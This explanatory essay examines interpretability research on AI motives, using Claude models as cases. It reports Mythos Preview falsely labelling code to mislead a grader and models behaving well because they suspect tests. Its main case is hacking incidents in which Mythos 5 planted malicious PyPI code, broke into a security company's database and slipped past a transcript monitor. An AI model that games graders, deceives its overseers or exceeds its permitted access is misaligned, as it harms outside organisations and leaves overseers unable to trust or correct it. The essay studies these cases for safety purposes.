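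The Hugging Face agents also kept to an aim for longer than any system in the earlier cases, working on the scorer for days. One agent, whose task was impossible, wrote up its findings and passed them to a newer agent with the same task, which then assigned parts of the work to many others. Williams counts this kind of planning as one of the marks of intention. But some of the commitment was in the text. Agents could recover the project by rereading their notes and the message board, so no single internal state had to last. The aim also depended on the setting. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software its customers use, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

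Reasoning from Astra that contains no bad motive offers little reassurance. If 100 runs in 1,000 involved deliberate evasion and a monitor reading the reasoning caught 11 of them without raising false alarms, the chance that an unflagged run involved evasion would be about 9%, down from 10%. Monitors that also see actions do better when the misbehaviour leaves a trace there, such as a connection to a forbidden server. Half-finished research leaves no such trace, and the model may give the same explanation for stopping as an honest model would.

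## Motives read from the activations of Claude models

METR's investigators had no readings of the agents' activations when they tried to work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic can read the activations of its own Claude models. In 2026, its researchers did so to check models before release and to investigate incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems. The readings were most useful when they led researchers to something they could confirm in another way, such as a fault in the training data. Researchers could establish much less from them about why a model had done harm.

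### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another foreign language to messages written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined one conversation that ended in Russian, using a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to translate the model's activations into text. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, which might otherwise have explained the reply. They suggested that Opus had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian.

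Opus still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They also counted mentions of languages in the explanations for five conversations, each of which switched to a different language. The right language appeared in the explanations well before Opus used it, and other foreign languages hardly ever appeared.

Because these readings appeared so early, the researchers suspected that supervised fine-tuning included faulty examples, with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in its original language. They later found such examples. A model trained to imitate these answers can lower its loss by using slight hints about which language the user really speaks.

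The researchers don't report retraining Opus without the faulty examples, so their explanation rests on how well the data fits the behaviour. They also chose conversations in which Opus had already switched languages, so the count doesn't show how often it formed the same suspicion and answered in English anyway. They found a belief about the user more than an intention, but it led them to a fault that Anthropic could fix.

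### A tool with the wrong answer

In another check, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus's instructions said that the user couldn't see the tool's output and that Opus must report results accurately. Opus reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned 492. An overseer would want to know whether Opus meant to deceive the user about the tool's output.

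According to the NLA explanations, Opus had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then went back to that answer. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that Opus registered the discrepancy as it wrote and had not planned to deceive anyone.

They checked the first part of this account with an attribution graph, the method used to trace Claude's planned rhyme. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Opus read the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the feature for the tool's 92 did. The graph doesn't test the second part, that Opus had no plan to deceive. That conclusion depends on the absence of any mention of deception in the NLA's descriptions of earlier tokens, and an NLA can leave out information that an activation contains.

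### Suspecting a test

Anthropic also ran Opus 4.6 through a test in which the model can blackmail an engineer called Kyle. In one run, Opus chose not to, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA explanations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

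Because nobody can look up what Opus believed, the researchers changed things that should make it more or less likely to suspect a test, and checked whether the readings changed too. They took 50 random tokens from Opus's response in each transcript and had the NLA explain each one. A language model then judged whether any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. Its judgments matched those of two researchers on 97% of the 186 explanations they had graded by hand.

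Anthropic first compared tests with real use. It reports signs of evaluation awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive behaviour while coding. The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 tests, and on seven of those 10 Opus never voiced any suspicion. In ordinary conversations on claude.ai, the rate was under 1%. The method also flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic's own staff using Claude to write code, and both were about designing tests.

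The weakness of this comparison is that the tests are recognisable from their content. Some explanations named SWE-bench. As in the audits of Marks's model, the NLA may have used its own knowledge to identify a benchmark from the subject matter, even if Opus had not identified it.

The researchers next had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. The rate of evaluation awareness fell or stayed level on all eleven tests, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Rewriting keeps the task the same, but it also removes wording that the NLA could have used to identify a test.

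Steering avoids that problem. The researchers built a steering direction from two matched prompts, only one of which said that Opus was being tested. On all six tests where they tried it, adding the direction raised the measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it. The test prompts stayed the same, so the readings were responding to something inside the model. But the researchers steered at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. The experiment therefore shows that an NLA can report an added signal, which is easier than reading a suspicion that arises without steering.

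The percentages don't measure how strongly Opus suspected a test. If a share p of explanations mentions a test, and the 50 explanations are independent, the chance of flagging a transcript is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

With p at 0.1%, the method would flag about 5% of transcripts, and with p at 0.6%, about 26%. The SWE-bench figure could therefore arise even if only one explanation in 170 mentioned a test. This estimate is rough because explanations from one transcript aren't independent, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also advise using the measure only to compare conditions.

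The method can also miss awareness that the model states in writing. Across the whole blackmail test, Opus wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion. One reason is that the 50 tokens sampled are a small part of a response that runs to thousands. But the explanations of tokens right beside a written suspicion didn't mention the suspicion either.

### Reasoning about a grader

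While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic told it not to use macros, a kind of shorthand for repeated code, in one task. The model used one anyway, then set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". NLA explanations described the model as thinking about a grader and treating the variable as a way to mislead the grader, though the model wrote nothing of the kind.

Anyone who read the script could have seen that the label was false. The NLA's output suggested whom the label was meant to fool, which comes close to reading an intention. The published example includes no causal test of that interpretation, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran one on Opus 4.6 in a simpler setting.

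Researchers asked Opus for a random odd number and, in some runs, added a line to its instructions showing that even numbers earned a reward. Opus always gave an odd number without that line, but with it nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The NLA explanations showed that Opus knew about the reward, suspected a test and was considering both kinds of answer.

The researchers then edited the explanations to say that even numbers brought a penalty, turned the edit into a steering direction, and applied it at the end of the line about the reward. Opus gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered it in a random direction. This is better evidence than the edit that replaced Claude's rabbit with a mouse. In that edit the new word was the answer, so steering might just have made that word more likely, whereas changing "reward" to "penalty" doesn't name any number.

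The result is fragile, because small changes to the prompt altered which kind of number Opus gave, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour reliably through Anthropic's public interface. It also concerns a different model from the one that wrote the false label.

### Words a model is ready to use

An NLA produces whole paragraphs, some of them partly invented. In July 2026, Anthropic published a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). It produces a ranked list of single words that it estimates an activation makes the model more likely to use, either immediately or later in the text.

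To build the lens, the researchers measure how a tiny change in the activation h at one layer and position t would alter the network's final-layer activations at that position and every later one, t′. They average the result over many positions in 1,000 texts:

J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t]

J is a table of numbers that converts an activation from that layer into the form the network uses just before it picks a word. The network's own last step, W, then gives every token a score:

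lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(Jh))

Here "norm" rescales the activation and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging matters because an activation might promote "rabbit" in one poem for reasons specific to that poem. A direction that promotes "rabbit" across many texts is more likely to represent the rabbit in a form the model can put into words.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. As it did, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which track the counting, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". None of these words appeared in its answer.

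The paper compares these representations to the global workspace theory of the human brain. In that theory, many specialised processes run outside awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space that many of them can use. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model could report the words in the lens, bring them to mind on instruction, reason with them and apply them to varied tasks. When they suppressed all of these representations, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it had to do internally.

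The most important results for oversight come from safety tests. Words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" appeared in the lens but not in the model's output. "Fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared when the model was being tested, and removing those representations could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise hadn't. At least some of its good behaviour in tests therefore depended on recognising them as tests. The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code.

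Researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever it was interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing the representations of these words largely undid the improvement, which is evidence that they helped cause it.

Much of the response concerned consciousness. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache see several close similarities to the human workspace, and Anthropic revised its report partly in answer to their questions. Anthropic also acknowledges important differences in the report. For example, information circulates in loops in the brain's workspace but passes through a language model's layers in one direction. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, asks how new the finding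 is, since Anthropic had already traced hidden reasoning and planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In practice, an overseer can't tell from single words who is doing what. "Leverage" could mean the model plans to use Kyle's affair against him, has noticed that it could, or is deciding not to. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that the basic lens misses concepts that take more than one token to name, and that its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network.

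### Claude on the real internet

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. It found a fourth in August. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden string. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic first attributed the attacks to Claude mistaking real systems for part of the exercise. Claude had often written this in its reasoning. An outside critic objected that people need a better account of what a model believes when it reasons towards a convenient conclusion. By the end of August, Anthropic had listed motivated reasoning among the causes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September,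 Anthropic withdrew its original claim in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), saying that it should not have relied only on what Claude said it believed.

The assessment examines three of the models closely.

| Model | What it wrote about its target | What happened when researchers reran it with edits | What activations suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It was part of a simulation | Signs that the target was real hardly changed its actions, but a plain statement did | Some unvoiced doubt |
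| Internal research model | It was part of a replica of the internet, until the model recognised a real company | It stopped every time if its reasoning began by saying that the company was real | Making excuses at one point, but no hidden belief |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It was a real site that belonged to the exercise | Signs that it lacked permission reduced the attacks, but signs that the site was real did not | No result reported |

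Mythos 5's case was the most serious. It decided to plant malicious code in PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and took over a thousand actions to get an account. Fifteen outside systems installed its package. One of them leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database.

At one point Mythos 5 wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, but then concluded, fairly confidently, that the internet was simulated. To see whether it could have told that the system was real, Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so in about 1% of cases.

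That gap overstates the bias somewhat. The copies were answering a direct question, and they hadn't read the instruction that there was no internet access, an instruction that gave a fair reason to expect a simulation. The reruns are stronger evidence. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the researchers added signs that the system was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the added signs.

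If Mythos 5 was attacking only because it thought nobody could get hurt, weakening that belief should have made it attack less. The belief apparently mattered less than Mythos 5's reasoning suggested, because the model behaved as if strong evidence against it was not enough reason to stop. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route in every run, but in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

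### Doubt beneath the reasoning

Anthropic then looked for signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down. Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in its written reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA explanations included a claim that something was real, although nothing in the nearby text did. Anthropic also used a second tool, the template lens, which compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word. With this tool, it found words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in a matched set.

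Anthropic calls this evidence weak. When the NLA reported that a payment page was real, it may have been giving its own judgement of the page rather than the model's. An NLA works from one activation at a time, without the surrounding context, and copies of Mythos 5 usually judged the evidence to be real when they saw it out of context.

At many points in the transcript, the researchers also asked Mythos 5 whether it might be doing harm. For 4% of its 2,430 denials, NLA explanations repeatedly described it as making excuses, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that its actions were harmless, so the explanations may describe only that text.

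For the internal research model, NLA explanations consistently suggested excuse-making at one point, after it had established that its internet access was real and was still finding reasons to carry on. The researchers also asked the model whether it would attack a target it knew was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but carried on with its task anyway in 210 of those. Ten of the 210 showed a stable sign of excuse-making. Anthropic found no such sign in answers where the model stopped, but only 15 answers to this question were available for that comparison. Even if the rate were the same 10 in 210, a group of 15 would show no sign about half the time.

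Opus 4.7 was easier to understand without examining its activations. It wrote that its target was a real website with real users, but assumed that the site was part of the exercise because it was reachable and its name matched. In reruns, the model acted against the site about 69% of the time. The rate was 67% when a business record showed that the company was real, 23% when a banner said that access was not permitted, and zero when the user added a firm note. The model's mistaken belief that it had permission was therefore part of why it acted, as its written reasoning implied.

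Anthropic says it trusts the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less sure about the reruns and the activation tools. The Mythos 5 case shows the risk of relying on written reasoning, which also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't.

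All of this is Anthropic's account of its own models. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its analysis. It has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, with access to more transcripts and to Anthropic's staff. In a separate incident, models that the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given internet access took 19 actions to try to hack outsiders. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute was unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

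### Two laboratories change course

These investigations are part of a wider change in what researchers look for inside models. For years, the leading teams hoped to explain how all the pieces of a network produce its behaviour. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved away from that goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) argues for working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress by results. In his talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example.

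Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift on 3 December 2026, saying that it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Its priorities include finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that investigators increasingly need to know what a model was thinking when it did harm.

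Researchers using either approach accept a partial view of the network to get usable results. DeepMind's researchers test methods on stand-in tasks where they can measure success, so their approach is most reliable where they already know the answer. Lindsey writes about improving and evaluating activation monitors as well as deploying them, so that work is unfinished.

The computation required is a further obstacle. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation it explains, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The internal research model generated roughly 50,000 tokens about whether the internet was real, and explaining each of them would take about 25 million tokens.

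### What the activations added

Overseers can read some of these models' beliefs before they affect behaviour. Opus 4.6 represented its user as a Russian speaker well before it replied in Russian, though the English prompt gave little sign of this. Plans and aims are harder to read. The nearest examples are the trick on the grader in Mythos Preview and the word "secretly" in another model, though Anthropic had trained that second model to write malicious code.

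Several of these states affect behaviour. Changing the reward to a penalty changed which numbers Opus chose, and removing the sense that a scenario was fake could change how a model behaved in it. The incident assessments don't show this for the states read from activations, because the reruns changed the text the models read. A direct test would be to strengthen whatever represents "this is real" in Mythos 5 without changing the transcript, and check whether the model still uploads the package.

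Mythos 5 pursued its task for more than 1,800 actions, but much of what kept it on that task may have been in its text. When the researchers reminded it which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing in the text, but only 40% of the time if three turns of its own activity followed. Its denials of harm also depended partly on the text. Software condensed its working text twice during the run, and after the second time, the share of answers in which it admitted possible harm to real systems rose from near zero to about 40%.

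These models could have had hidden motives even if the NLA found none. It did not detect suspicions that Opus had written down a few tokens away, so it could easily miss one that a model never wrote. For most of the internal research model's transcript, Anthropic found no unvoiced belief that the model's targets were real. The model may have been sincerely mistaken, or it may have had doubts that the NLA did not detect.
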